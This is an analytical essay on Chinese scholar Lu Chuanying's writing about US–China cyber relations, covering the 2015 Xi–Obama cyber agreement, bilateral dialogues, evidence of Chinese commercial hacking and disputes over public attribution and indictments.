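# Lu Chuanying on US–China cyber relations and unofficial cyber dialogue

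## Lu Chuanying and the cyber disputes he writes about

Lu Chuanying is a Chinese scholar of cyberspace governance, the study of the rules by which states, companies and technical bodies run the internet and restrain one another's conduct on it. He is a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai and previously worked for years at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a government-affiliated think tank. Since 2015 he has written in English about US–China disputes over hacking. He writes about which kinds of hacking states may practise, how they should respond when they catch an intruder, and how the two governments can keep talking when each suspects the other of being inside its networks. He has also met American experts in unofficial talks on these issues and signed joint studies with some of them. The Chinese state funds the institutions where he has made his career,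 so readers can easily confuse his opinions with Beijing's.

Lu's first degree was in computer science. He then earned a master's and a doctorate in international politics and held visiting fellowships at Oxford and at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, according to SIIS's staff page, *Lu Chuanying*. He also studied at the joint centre of Johns Hopkins University and Nanjing University. He edited a Chinese journal on information security, belonged to a China–EU working group on the digital economy, and worked on research projects sponsored by the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

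The date of his move to Tongji is uncertain. The Bonn research centre CASSIS still placed him at SIIS on 23 May 2023, in *Dr. Chuanying Lu*. By May 2026, when he gave the Shanghai Forum talk *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*, he was vice dean of Tongji's School of Political Science and International Relations. He is also a non-resident fellow of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to CISS's profile, *LU Chuanying*.

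### How close his employers stand to the state

SIIS was founded in 1960. Yan Wei wrote in the magazine *Beijing Review* that it was once a small, secretive body that existed only to supply the government with information. It has since become an academic institute with journals and foreign visitors, but it still devotes much of its effort to advising officials. In its annual report for 2019, SIIS (2020) counted more than 250 policy reports to officials, compared with eight books and about thirty papers in leading journals.

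Xin (2019) reports in *Chinese Foreign Policy Think Tanks' Policy Influence* that the Shanghai Municipal Government funds SIIS, decides its appointments and occasionally gives it instructions on particular research questions. The Foreign Ministry issues most of the guidance on its research. In studying how think tanks contributed to China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, Xin found that SIIS had closer links with the central ministries than with Shanghai policymakers.

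The cyber centre that Lu directed is even closer to policymakers. SIIS founded it in December 2018 with the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), Fudan, Nanjing and Xiamen universities, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and others. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), one of the joint studies that Lu signed, lists these founders and describes the centre as serving "the highest levels of Chinese policymaking" on cyberspace and foreign relations. SIIS's *Introduction* now names the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the top-level body for internet policy, as its partner in the centre. SIIS's page for the *Center for International Cyberspace Governance* no longer lists Lu among the staff and names Feng Shuai as the centre's only expert.

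Tongji also has close ties to the government. In July 2018, the Cyberspace Administration and the Education Ministry approved a research base on cyberspace governance there, one of ten in the country. The base sends the regulator regular newsletters, and its research priorities include putting "China-led rules" for cyberspace into practice, according to Tongji University's *Tongji Base for Research on International Governance of Cyberspace* (2021). CISS lists Lu as deputy director of a centre that is probably the one the base set up, since their names are almost the same.

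A researcher with these funders could hardly campaign against Chinese policy and keep his post. That is an inference from his funding, though, and it is far from enough to show that Lu is a spokesman. None of his listed posts is a government office, and he publishes under his own name.

Lu also stays closer to the official line in some articles than in others. The author page *Lu Chuanying* on the commentary website China-US Focus lists eight pieces he wrote between January 2015 and July 2022. The summary of one from 2016, in which China "shares the same goals with all other countries" in cyberspace, reads like a ministry statement. The title of his later academic article, *Security Dilemmas, Evolutionary Order of Cyberspace, and the Chinese Solution*, also sounds official; in its own 2019 report, SIIS praises Chinese diplomacy for contributing "Chinese wisdom and solutions". The first of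 the eight pieces, on the hacking of Sony Pictures, does not read this way, and a second version of it criticises Beijing directly.

### Kinds of talks and kinds of spying

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. Track I talks are negotiations between governments. In May 2026, for example, the Chinese and American heads of state agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence. Track II talks are between scholars, former officials and other private individuals, who cannot bind their governments. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held fourteen rounds of a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019.

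In Track 1.5 dialogues, serving officials join non-officials, usually in a private capacity. One example is the cyber dialogue between CSIS and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank. A participant reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) that it had reached its tenth round by January 2017, with government officials, analysts and academics taking part.

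People use these labels loosely. In June 2014 Politico ran the headline "China skips Track Two U.S. cybersecurity event" about a CSIS meeting that officials from more than a dozen governments had attended, which would make it Track 1.5. The EastWest Institute's *Piin-Fen Kok Weighs in on U.S-China Cyber Relations* recounts the episode, which also shows that official disputes can disrupt informal talks. Chinese officials stayed away shortly after the United States indicted five PLA officers for hacking.

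Public attribution means openly naming the state or group held responsible for a cyber operation. In December 2014, for example, the US government blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures. Sony had confirmed in late November that intruders had crippled its networks and taken large quantities of personal and commercial data, according to *China's Position on the Sony Attack* (Wilson, 2015), a staff report for a US congressional commission. The US government had never before directly accused another country of an attack on that scale on American soil, according to a news summary on ChinaFile's *Sony* page.

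The last distinction matters most in the disputes Lu writes about, but the two governments do not agree that it exists. American officials separate spying for the state from commercial cyber espionage, which is hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of companies. The National Bureau of Asian Research (2015) classed the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, as political and military espionage, which is the first kind. The indictment of the PLA officers alleged the second kind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* describes a military unit breaking into American firms for information useful to Chinese state-owned enterprises.

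The technique may be identical in both cases, so the distinction depends on who benefits, which is harder to determine when the company is state-owned. In *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014*, Segal summed up the American position as a distinction between "good spying" that every country does and "bad spying" that none should do. He saw no sign that Beijing would accept this distinction. In a June 2014 speech, Vice Foreign Minister Li Baodong complained of "double standards" and of a country that drew lines to suit its own interests.

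### Snowden and the official working group

The two governments tried to deal with these questions directly before Lu began writing about them in English. On 13 April 2013, during a visit to China, Secretary of State John Kerry announced a joint working group on cybersecurity. American officials complained mainly about the theft of intellectual property from private companies, and in May a Defense Department report for the first time accused the Chinese government and military of cyberattacks. China publicly denied the accusation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013) reported that James Lewis, a former American official at CSIS, told a congressional hearing that in private the Chinese "aren't disavowing it anymore".

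In June, before the group had met, Edward Snowden's disclosures changed the argument. Snowden, a former contractor for the US signals intelligence service, the National Security Agency (NSA), told the South China Morning Post (*Snowden reveals more US cyberspying details*) that the agency had hacked Chinese mobile phone companies to collect millions of text messages. He said it had also attacked the network backbone at Tsinghua University and computers at the Hong Kong headquarters of Pacnet, which owned one of the region's largest undersea cable networks. His documents covered four years and included internet addresses and dates.

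The United States considered NSA surveillance ordinary state intelligence work, and senior officials in Washington said that comparing it with Chinese industrial espionage was like comparing "apples and oranges". The disclosures nevertheless gave Beijing an obvious reply to any accusation. In July 2013, a commentator at the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that they would make American charges easier to deflect and progress in bilateral talks very slow.

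The working group still met, in Washington on 8 July 2013, with civilian and military officials from both countries. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2013) records that the two sides recognised the group as their main platform for bilateral talks on cyber issues, undertook to discuss international norms, and agreed to strengthen cooperation between their computer emergency response teams, the technical units that handle network incidents. They planned a second meeting by the end of the year. These were modest results. A more substantial step had come in June at the United Nations, where China accepted for the first time that existing international law applies in cyberspace.

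The group lasted ten months from its first meeting. On 19 May 2014, the day Washington announced the indictment of the five officers, Foreign Ministry spokesman Qin Gang suspended China's participation, citing a "lack of sincerity" on the American side. Qin said the Chinese government and military had never taken part in stealing trade secrets, the charges were based on fabricated facts, and China was itself a victim of American hacking and surveillance, as Xinhua reported in *China suspends cyber working group activities with US to protest cyber theft* (2014).

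Within weeks of the suspension, the United States wanted to resume the talks. Assistant Secretary of State Daniel Russel told Pennington that they were "useful and important" (*U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China*, 2014). A year later the group was still suspended, and a Chinese spokesman said it was up to the United States to create the conditions for dialogue, according to Reuters' *China says up to United States to resume cyber security talks* (2015).

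Some contact continued after the suspension. USC's *China, US re-connect on cyber talk* describes an industry forum in Washington where Lu Wei, the minister in charge of China's internet information office, joined an American under secretary of state and some 150 others. The forum was a poor substitute for the suspended channel, which had included both militaries.

### The Sony article

Lu's first article for China-US Focus, *Sony Hack Provides an Opportunity to Resume China-US Cyber Dialogue*, appeared on 12 January 2015, while the working group was frozen. It starts with President Obama's trouble naming what North Korea was supposed to have done, which he settled on calling "cyber vandalism". Lu thought this reflected a real difficulty, since no clear boundary separates an online attack from terrorism or war, and there are no widely accepted rules for how a victim may respond. Even the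 United States had few ways to punish an isolated, nuclear-armed country. Any government could find itself in the same position, so he thought states should first agree on norms. That work had stalled because they disagreed about cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state may govern the internet within its own borders.

His case for cooperation rests on shared exposure. Terrorists could route an attack through any country's networks, so governments need to share information and investigate together. The two economies are also entangled. American firms such as Cisco and Microsoft supply much of China's internet infrastructure, while Americans own shares in Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. (Lu puts all three on the NASDAQ exchange, which was true only of Baidu.)

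Lu did not want to revive the old working group, which he called "a failed test to build trust." He suggested that the Americans had pushed too hard in it, or were not ready to change their stance after the Snowden leaks. He proposed instead that the two leaders first agree on general principles and leave specific cases aside. Foreign ministries, police, industry departments and armed forces would then each talk to their counterparts. He thought the military talks were especially important because the armed forces both make cyber policy and carry it out.

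The verdict on the working group is harsher than others at the time. An earlier China-US Focus article, also critical of the indictment, credited the group with easing tension until the charges ended that trend. Russel evidently thought the group worth reviving. Lu does report asking cyber policymakers on both sides about bilateral relations, and hearing disappointment and anger from the Chinese and frustration from the Americans.

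The Sony hack was a promising occasion for cooperation only if China was willing to help investigate its ally, North Korea, and Lu does not discuss whether it was. He also does not explain how two governments that had just quarreled over evidence would investigate together.

SIIS reposted a second version on 13 January from the blog CogitAsia, under the nearly identical title *Sony Hack Provides an Opportunity to Resume China-U.S. Cyber Dialogue* (2015). In the China-US Focus text, Lu himself calls the indictment "unnecessary" and says it played up the Chinese threat. That sentence is missing from the CogitAsia text, where he instead reports that "China believes" Washington broke a diplomatic consensus and used humiliation as a tactic. The CogitAsia text also includes criticism of China that the other lacks. Lu writes that China's "ineffective high-level coordination mechanism" and limited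 expertise in cybersecurity had hindered communication during the talks. An editor may have changed either text, but SIIS was willing to repost the more self-critical one.

Both versions repeat Beijing's complaint that the Americans gave no evidence and no warning before they indicted the officers. Lu seems to have been free to say that Beijing had handled the dispute badly, but in neither version does he repeat Qin's flat denial that China steals trade secrets or concede the charge. His proposal that the leaders should go first was tried that September, when Xi Jinping and Obama made their political commitments on cyber matters.

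## The 2015 Xi–Obama agreement and its weakening

In the weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, the Obama administration was reportedly preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals over hacking. In *Stabilizing Cybersecurity in the U.S.-China Relationship*, Segal (2015) thought new cooperative measures were unlikely in that climate and hoped at most that the two sides would keep talking. But on 25 September the presidents announced commitments on cybersecurity, and both governments published the text.

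### What the two presidents promised

The commitments fill four short paragraphs of the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has the same wording under item 48, so neither side could later claim to have agreed to something different.

Each government agreed to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. Each would investigate, collect electronic evidence, curb hostile activity from its territory and report the results, within the limits of its laws. The two governments also welcomed a July 2015 report by a UN group of governmental experts on how states should behave in cyberspace, and agreed to set up a senior experts' group to continue that discussion. They created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime,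 to meet twice a year, and a hotline for problems in handling requests for help.

The remaining paragraph deals with commercial cyber espionage. Each government promises not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with the aim of giving companies or industries a competitive edge.

The clause does not cover stealing personnel files from a government agency, as in the hack of the Office of Personnel Management, or breaking into an aircraft maker to help one's own air force, even if the stolen files are trade secrets. It covers theft, so it does not apply to sabotage. A government can also claim that it did not know what hackers on its soil were doing, and the text includes no penalty and designates no one to judge intent.

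Still, Xi had accepted in writing a distinction between spying for commercial gain and other spying, which Chinese officials had dismissed as a double standard a year earlier. Obama gave up little in return. At the joint press conference, transcribed in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said that the United States did not practise cyber economic espionage for commercial gain.

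Lu calls the agreement the "six-point consensus" after the six subjects he counts in it in *Cyber Strategies of Great Powers* (2015): malicious attacks, commercial espionage, rule-making, cybercrime, trade in information technology, and security reviews of foreign investment. The last two are missing from the cyber paragraphs but match items 11 and 6 of the Chinese outcome list. In item 11, both countries promised that cybersecurity rules for commercial technology would not discriminate or unnecessarily restrict products by nationality. In item 6, they promised that investment reviews would deal only with genuine national security concerns.

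Lu's wider count became important later. American measures against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei arguably fall under these two headings. So do Chinese rules of the kind Segal described in 2015, which required technology companies to hand over source code and build back doors into encrypted products.

### Lu's first two assessments

In December 2015, Lu valued the agreement mainly as a signal. Snowden's disclosures had made cyber cooperation between major powers harder, and the United States and Russia had already called off their own. He called the new text "the prototype agreement on cyber cooperation", pointing to the deals that soon followed between the United States and South Korea and between China and Britain. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, also described the British deal as similar and expected a German one in 2016. The agreement did serve as a prototype,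 at least in its wording, since the G20 leaders adopted almost the same sentence on commercial theft in November 2015.

Lu did not think the agreement would end the rivalry. The major powers were building up their cyber forces, and he saw data as a source of power and wealth that states would compete to collect. As evidence, he cited Obama's refusal to put a civilian in charge of the NSA or separate it from the military's Cyber Command. He gave no comparable Chinese example. He also thought the two countries disagreed over values as well as particular policies, which would keep cyber issues political.

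To build on the agreement, Lu proposed that both countries promise not to attack financial institutions and other bodies that the world economy depends on, and that they share information about threats to banks from third parties. The promise would have gone beyond the 2015 text by covering sabotage. It was a sensible place to start, because a banking collapse would probably hurt China almost as badly as the United States.

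Nine months later, Lu was less satisfied in *America Should Be More Sincere in Collaborating on Network Security* (2016), published in Huanqiu, the Chinese-language edition of the state-run Global Times. He credited both governments with effective work, but thought the results were still far from real mutual trust. Most of the results were responses to emergencies such as the Snowden affair and the indictment of the PLA officers, while joint rule-making had progressed slowly.

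Lu bases the article's argument on the Chinese term for confidence-building measures, which literally means measures for building trust. In Lu's view, the Americans focused on the measures and neglected to build trust. They kept reminding China to honour its promises while resisting its ideas on cyber sovereignty and its World Internet Conference, and they gave little attention to its worries about network attacks and mass intelligence gathering.

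Asking a partner to keep a promise is hardly insincere, and a contributor to War on the Rocks argued that the two sides would build trust by carrying out the agreement. But Lu had a point that the agreement was unbalanced, since its espionage clause addressed the main American complaint and the text left out China's complaint about NSA surveillance.

### The dialogues and the hotline

The U.S. government saw the ministerial dialogue as the way to make both sides keep their commitments, according to a joint statement published by the U.S. Department of Justice. Attorney General Loretta Lynch, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson and State Councilor Guo Shengkun chaired its first meeting in Washington on 1 December 2015. Its main task was to review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests (U.S. Department of Justice, 2015). Beijing Review reported that the ministers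 agreed the hotline would connect officials at ministerial and vice-ministerial level.

The second round took place in Beijing on 14 June 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) names Guo as co-chair but lists only unnamed "representatives" for the American side. According to The Diplomat's *U.S.-China dialogue on fighting cybercrime*, the American cabinet members stayed home after the mass shooting in Orlando, and the talks dropped to sub-ministerial level.

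A third round took place in Washington on 7 December, according to China Daily's *Third US-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). CyberScoop reported that the two sides launched the hotline and agreed to begin sharing indicators of compromise, the technical traces an intruder leaves behind. The hotline had taken more than a year to set up. The ministers planned to meet next in China in 2017, according to Nextgov's *US-China Cyber Dialogue to Continue Under Trump* (2016).

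At Mar-a-Lago in April 2017, President Donald Trump and Xi reorganized official contacts into four dialogues. The one on law enforcement and cybersecurity replaced the ministerial talks. When it met that October, officials promised to keep carrying out the 2015 commitments and to make full use of the hotline, according to Digital Watch's *First US-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue takes place*. They also reaffirmed the ban on commercial cyber espionage, the Council on Foreign Relations noted.

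The dialogue seems to have met only that once. In February 2021, SIIS asked the two governments to resume their cyber talks and restore the mechanisms for them, so the system set up in 2015 had lapsed by then.

Lu reviewed these changes in *China-US Cyberspace Relations in the Trump Era* (2017). He was most worried about the armed forces, which had sat in the 2013 working group but had no place in the 2015 dialogue. Lu blamed their absence on the indictment of the five officers, which he said "completely destroyed the hard-won mutual trust". The official text lists police, justice, intelligence and internet agencies but no defence ministry. It includes the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, which Lu leaves out of his own list of the Chinese participants.

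He considered the lack of trust between the militaries the biggest risk. The armed forces might have discussed the topics proposed in a 2019 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank: a ban on operations like Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iranian nuclear facilities, and ways to limit the damage after an attack, for example by building self-destruct mechanisms into the code. Police ministries could hardly have settled such questions. The two militaries later restored general communications, according to Responsible Statecraft, but not a channel specific to cyber operations.

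### Whether China kept its promise

Lu also wrote in December 2017 that the 2015 dialogue had "solved" the theft of business secrets. There was some evidence for this. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations.

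The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Private security executives and government advisers concluded that China seemed to be keeping its pledge, Reuters reported in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

The dates don't fit that conclusion very well. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and a large part of the fall from the 2014 peak had already happened by the time the agreement was reached. The Jackson School of International Studies at the University of Washington described FireEye's data as a drop from nearly 40 cases a month to fewer than ten after the agreement, which makes the agreement look decisive. FireEye found a further drop just before Xi's visit, but suspected that Beijing wanted to avoid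 embarrassment during the summit.

FireEye preferred other explanations. Xi was bringing the military's scattered hacking units under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to use state equipment for private jobs. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail since 2013. The United States had also indicted the PLA officers and then threatened sanctions. This last explanation is awkward for Lu, because it would mean the indictment he blamed for destroying trust may have helped reduce the hacking.

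Some of the activity may have moved. Reuters reported that a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky had seen groups using Chinese-language tools carry out a flurry of new spying against Russian agencies and targets in India, Japan and South Korea (Gadgets 360, 2016). The Jackson School cites a New York Times report that the best-known PLA hacking unit, Unit 61398, had largely stopped operating and that its hackers had dispersed to other organisations. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly through its own customers, so its figure would also have fallen if hackers had become more careful.

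Another weakness of the count as a test of the agreement is that it covers all intrusions, against public bodies as well as companies, while the clause forbids only theft for commercial advantage. Thirteen of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In one case, intruders at an American technology company packaged data on navigation software, apparently to steal it. FireEye noted that navigation technology could serve military or economic ends equally well, and that outsiders could not tell which without knowing who would use the data. It also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups to the same degree.

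Three months after Lu called the problem solved, the Trump administration said it was not. The US Trade Representative concluded in a 215-page report that the Chinese government had "conducted and supported cyber intrusions into US commercial networks" for over a decade, as quoted by Asia Times. The report followed an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to unfair practices.

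An update that November found that the theft had grown in "frequency and sophistication" since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. The update drew on renewed activity seen by the security companies FireEye and CrowdStrike, according to Softpedia's *Chinese failed to fix unfair practices behind trade conflict*. In May 2024, the USTR reported that China had "even become more aggressive" in cyber intrusions and cybertheft.

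These findings deserve some caution because the same office was making the case for tariffs. The period of over a decade also includes many years before the agreement. In his memorandum on the March finding, published in the Federal Register (2018), Trump said the intrusions served China's "military modernization" as well as its economic development, and the 2015 clause does not forbid theft for military purposes. Even so, the finding of continued theft and security companies' reports of new activity make the word "solved" hard to defend.

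China rejected the investigation when it opened in August 2017, calling the American decision "irresponsible" and the criticism "not objective", according to the National Law Review. As in its earlier denials, Beijing disputed the evidence in general terms without addressing particular intrusions, which leaves outsiders little to check.

### Trust without verification

In February 2021, shortly after Joe Biden took office, SIIS published *Competition Without Catastrophe*, a report that Lu wrote with scholars from several Chinese think tanks. The institute's president summarised the report in *Safeguarding Strategic Stability to Promote Common Well-being* (Chen, 2021). The group expected Biden to bring back parts of Obama's cyber policy but keep what it called Trump's "containment and suppression" of China. It recommended resuming official talks, rebuilding confidence-building measures between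 the militaries, and working out together how international law applies in a crisis. It also called for cooperation on digital trade and an agreed boundary between scientific exchange and national security.

Zheng writes in *Cybersecurity* that the report still identified "significant scope for cybersecurity cooperation". Zheng also notes that the chairman of SIIS's academic council was the brother of Yang Jiechi, China's top diplomat. The report is best read as the view of an institute that advises the government, with Lu as one of several contributors.

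Five months later he made his own argument in *How to Rebuild Cybertrust* (2021). It starts from the idea that digital technology naturally leads to confrontation and that people have to build institutions for cooperation. He wrote that the 2015 agreement had steadied relations and still mattered, but that the two governments had failed to develop it. Without trust, he argued, they could easily undo anything they agreed.

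Lu thinks that "trust but verify", the approach used in nuclear arms control, is very hard to apply in cyberspace. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but nobody can accurately measure a country's stock of hacking tools or what they can do, and many technologies can hide who is using them. He concludes that the two sides have to build trust through policy. Each believes the other's actions broke that trust, so each can help restore it by visibly changing what it does.

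He then lists the actions that damaged trust "from China's perspective": publicly tracing attacks to the Chinese government or military, international initiatives that treat China as an enemy, and the crackdown on companies such as Huawei. He adds, in his own voice, that American accusers "rarely produce any evidence". He criticises the Clean Network, a Trump programme that pressed other countries to keep Chinese technology out of their networks, and Canada's detention, at American request, of Meng Wanzhou, the daughter of Huawei's founder. He also calls it unjustified to keep suppressing Tencent and ByteDance when both had offered to set up independent American organisations and comply with local rules.

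Lu's principle applies to both countries, but his examples include no Chinese action that damaged trust and no Chinese policy that should change. He allows that the United States "can raise concerns about trusting China", but he doesn't say what the concerns might be or mention the Trade Representative's findings, which are an obvious candidate. In 2015 he had at least criticised China's poor coordination in the talks.

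Besides being one-sided, Lu's list asks Washington only for public steps. Anyone could see whether it had stopped accusing China or lifted its restrictions on Huawei. Washington mainly wants Beijing to end secret theft, which by Lu's own account is very difficult to verify. The United States would therefore be making concessions without being able to confirm that China had stopped the theft in return.

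Lu's argument is also stronger for weapons than for conduct. Nobody can count a state's hacking tools, but FireEye did count break-ins, though imperfectly, and the 2015 dialogue let ministers check whether the other side answered requests for help and how long it took. Lu himself suggests a partial solution when he says that China would work with the United States to investigate any clues about an attack. In 2015, Segal had proposed a more practical version, in which a joint team of experts from government, business and universities would investigate an attack on a third country so that the two sides could agree on what counts as evidence before arguing about their own cases.

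## Indictments and public accusations of hacking

The United States and China have never agreed on what counts as evidence of a cyberattack, but American officials and companies have publicly accused Chinese hackers for more than a decade. Lu responds most fully in his chapter "A Chinese Perspective on Public Cyber Attribution", published in March 2022 in Levite, Lu and colleagues' *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, a joint volume from SIIS and the Carnegie Endowment. Two other chapters explain why governments make such accusations. One is by Jon Bateman of Carnegie, and the other is by his colleagues June Lee and Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official.

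### From APT1 to the Microsoft Exchange hack

Lu starts with a February 2013 report by the American security company Mandiant on a hacking group it called APT1. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's name for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. Mandiant identified the group as Unit 61398 of the PLA and said it had stolen data from at least 141 organisations. China's Defence Ministry replied that the internet addresses Mandiant had relied on proved nothing. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of the unit with computer fraud, economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, and Beijing left the cyber working group in protest.

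A month before the charges, Lu and his SIIS colleague Shao Yuqun had attributed the uproar over APT1 to Obama's domestic political problems. In *Sino-US Cyber Controversy*, Shao and Lu (2014) wrote that internet companies and civil-liberties groups were resisting three bills on cybersecurity and online piracy, so the administration exaggerated the Chinese threat to win support for its plans. This is partly wrong, because the bills came from Congress, and the White House had criticised the piracy bills and threatened to veto the cybersecurity bill. Shao and Lu also called Mandiant "closely related to the U.S. military" but did not discuss its evidence.

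The next major charges came in December 2018, when the Justice Department accused two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, of breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and stealing their clients' confidential data. Prosecutors said the two had worked with the Ministry of State Security, and American officials called the thefts a breach of the 2015 agreement. The Chinese Foreign Ministry accused Washington of fabricating facts and told it to withdraw the charges.

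In July 2021 the White House accused hackers linked to the same ministry of exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. The EU, NATO, Japan and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance also issued statements. Lonergan (2021), in *What Makes This Attribution of Chinese Hacking Different*, described this as the largest group of countries yet to make a coordinated accusation. American prosecutors also charged four Chinese nationals working for the ministry over hacking between 2011 and 2018, and three US agencies published more than fifty techniques that Chinese hackers used.

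Not all the allies went as far as Washington. The EU referred to malicious activity "undertaken from the territory of China" but did not blame the ministry or the government. A Chinese spokesperson replied that Europe's conduct was inconsistent with its stated wish for more independence from the United States.

Lu (2021) replied that August in Huanqiu with *The Biden Administration's 3 Big Cybersecurity Misjudgments*. He noted that few allies would join the United States in sanctioning China, and concluded that Biden's policy was unpopular. But the allies had just made the accusation themselves, and their reluctance to impose sanctions does not show that they doubted it. Lu also thought Washington wanted a common enemy to distract Europeans from reports that the NSA had spied on their leaders with Danish help.

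The article contains Lu's most striking claim about evidence. In the English translation, he reports that the United States could support no more than five of 1,000 alleged cyberattacks. In the Chinese original, he writes hypothetically that if there were 1,000 accusations, the Americans could produce some evidence for at most five. The ratio expresses his impression, and he gives no list of cases for readers to check. The translation also calls the technical clues "valid", but Lu wrote only that such clues are everywhere.

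### Accusers and their evidence

Lu is more careful in his chapter from the following March. He grants that governments make accusations more rigorously than private organizations do, and that they release more detail when they bring criminal charges. He worries more about private accusers, because the public does not distinguish careful ones from careless ones. Security companies have services to sell, while newspapers and think tanks often depend on other people's data. He cites a 2018 Bloomberg story claiming that China had planted spyware in hardware made by the American company Supermicro. Apple, a Supermicro business partner, told Congress that the story was false.

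Levite and Lee agree that some companies publish accusations to advertise their skills, but add that others feel a duty to warn customers. Bateman points out that private accusers and leaks can also force a government to act. Mandiant named Unit 61398 more than a year before prosecutors did.

Lu considers the search for perfect proof futile. Cyber forensics is harder than ordinary detective work, accusers withhold details to protect their sources, and nobody cross-examines the evidence as they would in court. A government will probably deny a charge against its intelligence service "no matter how compelling the evidence may be", and he cites the US government's silence about Stuxnet as an example. He still wants accusers to present persuasive evidence, because otherwise an official charge would be no better than a private one.

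This argument also weakens the denials Beijing has issued since 2013, because outsiders learn nothing from a denial if governments deny true charges as firmly as false ones. Lu writes that some accused states deny an operation and then quietly stop it, which is close to what American officials hope an accusation will achieve.

The main American argument for secrecy is that an accuser who reveals how it caught an intruder may be unable to detect the next operation, and the intruder may learn to hide better. Bateman looked for US government accusations that later proved wrong and found none, though he concedes that only classified records could fully confirm that officials had reported their agencies' findings accurately.

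Lu's best counterexample is the 2020 presidential election. He writes that American intelligence officials warned of possible Chinese interference through cyber operations and later retracted the warning. (His footnote for the warning cites a think-tank article rather than the warning itself.) Bateman agrees that the Trump administration misled the public about China, but says officials did so by implying that China's open criticism of American policy was meant to defeat Trump, although intelligence analysts had concluded otherwise. On that account, officials misrepresented the motive for China's public criticism but did not invent a hack.

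Lu also objects that the two countries have unequal means of investigation. American investigators can get records from internet companies, domain-name bodies and financial agencies in the United States. A government without that access may honestly reach a different conclusion about the same case. He has a point about tracing an attack across the world, but the people and offices that Washington accuses are mostly in China, where Beijing can question them and American investigators cannot.

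Levite and Lee make the related argument that the more tightly a government controls and watches its territory, the more likely hackers there are to have at least its acquiescence, especially if it keeps ignoring warnings. The volume's conclusion, which Lu co-wrote, describes the American view that Beijing controls its networks well enough to know whether the accusations are true. This is a reasonable argument for holding China responsible for hackers it tolerates, but it doesn't show that anyone in Beijing ordered a particular break-in. Lu's demand for evidence therefore still applies where Washington alleges direct control.

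### What Washington wants from an accusation

According to Lu, an accused government struggles to understand why the accuser goes public when it could complain through existing channels. He thinks the United States makes public accusations to establish which kinds of hacking are unacceptable, to prepare for indictments and sanctions, and to serve political ends, as with warnings before elections.

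Lu reports that Beijing considers these purposes contradictory because Washington says it wants common rules but treats its own hacking as a sovereign right, and prosecutes Chinese officers for intelligence work that it also does. China believes that it has kept the 2015 agreement and that some American accusations stretch the agreement's meaning. Lu adds that exaggerated charges make Beijing less willing to cooperate. He cites an American claim that Chinese hackers had stolen data on COVID-19 vaccines. As he reads the evidence, it showed only that they had probed vaccine makers' networks for weaknesses.

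Most of this is a complaint about hypocrisy. A government can, without contradiction, want a rule against stealing trade secrets, charge people who break it and benefit politically. The conflict arises when Washington condemns spying that it would not give up itself.

Bateman partly concedes this. He writes that American aims vary from case to case and that officials' messages are sometimes ambiguous. He adds that Washington publicly accuses states of operations that break no international norm because it wants to deter such operations anyway. After the theft of the federal personnel records in 2015, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". Levite and Lee think it is unreasonable to expect a consistent policy, because officials have to weigh their confidence in the findings, the danger to sources, public pressure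 and the risk of escalation, and the balance changes with every incident.

It is uncertain whether accusations deter anyone. Bateman reports that most American experts believe naming a state is not enough to change its policy, and indictments rarely lead to arrests. But many analysts credit a combination of accusations, charges and threatened sanctions with helping Obama secure the 2015 agreement. Exposure can also cause hackers smaller problems, for instance when one can no longer travel safely or a unit has to replace its tools. An American official told The Record that exposure "puts sand in the gears" of Chinese operations.

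Lu could use these doubts to argue for fewer accusations. Bateman's account suggests that this argument would persuade few people in Washington, where critics mostly complain that accusations are too weak and want harsher penalties to go with them.

### Charging state hackers as criminals

Lu also objects to indictments because he considers it wrong for the United States to prosecute state espionage under domestic law. He argues that states hack to gather intelligence, not for criminal purposes, and that although the law is unsettled, the mainstream view is that international law permits such espionage.

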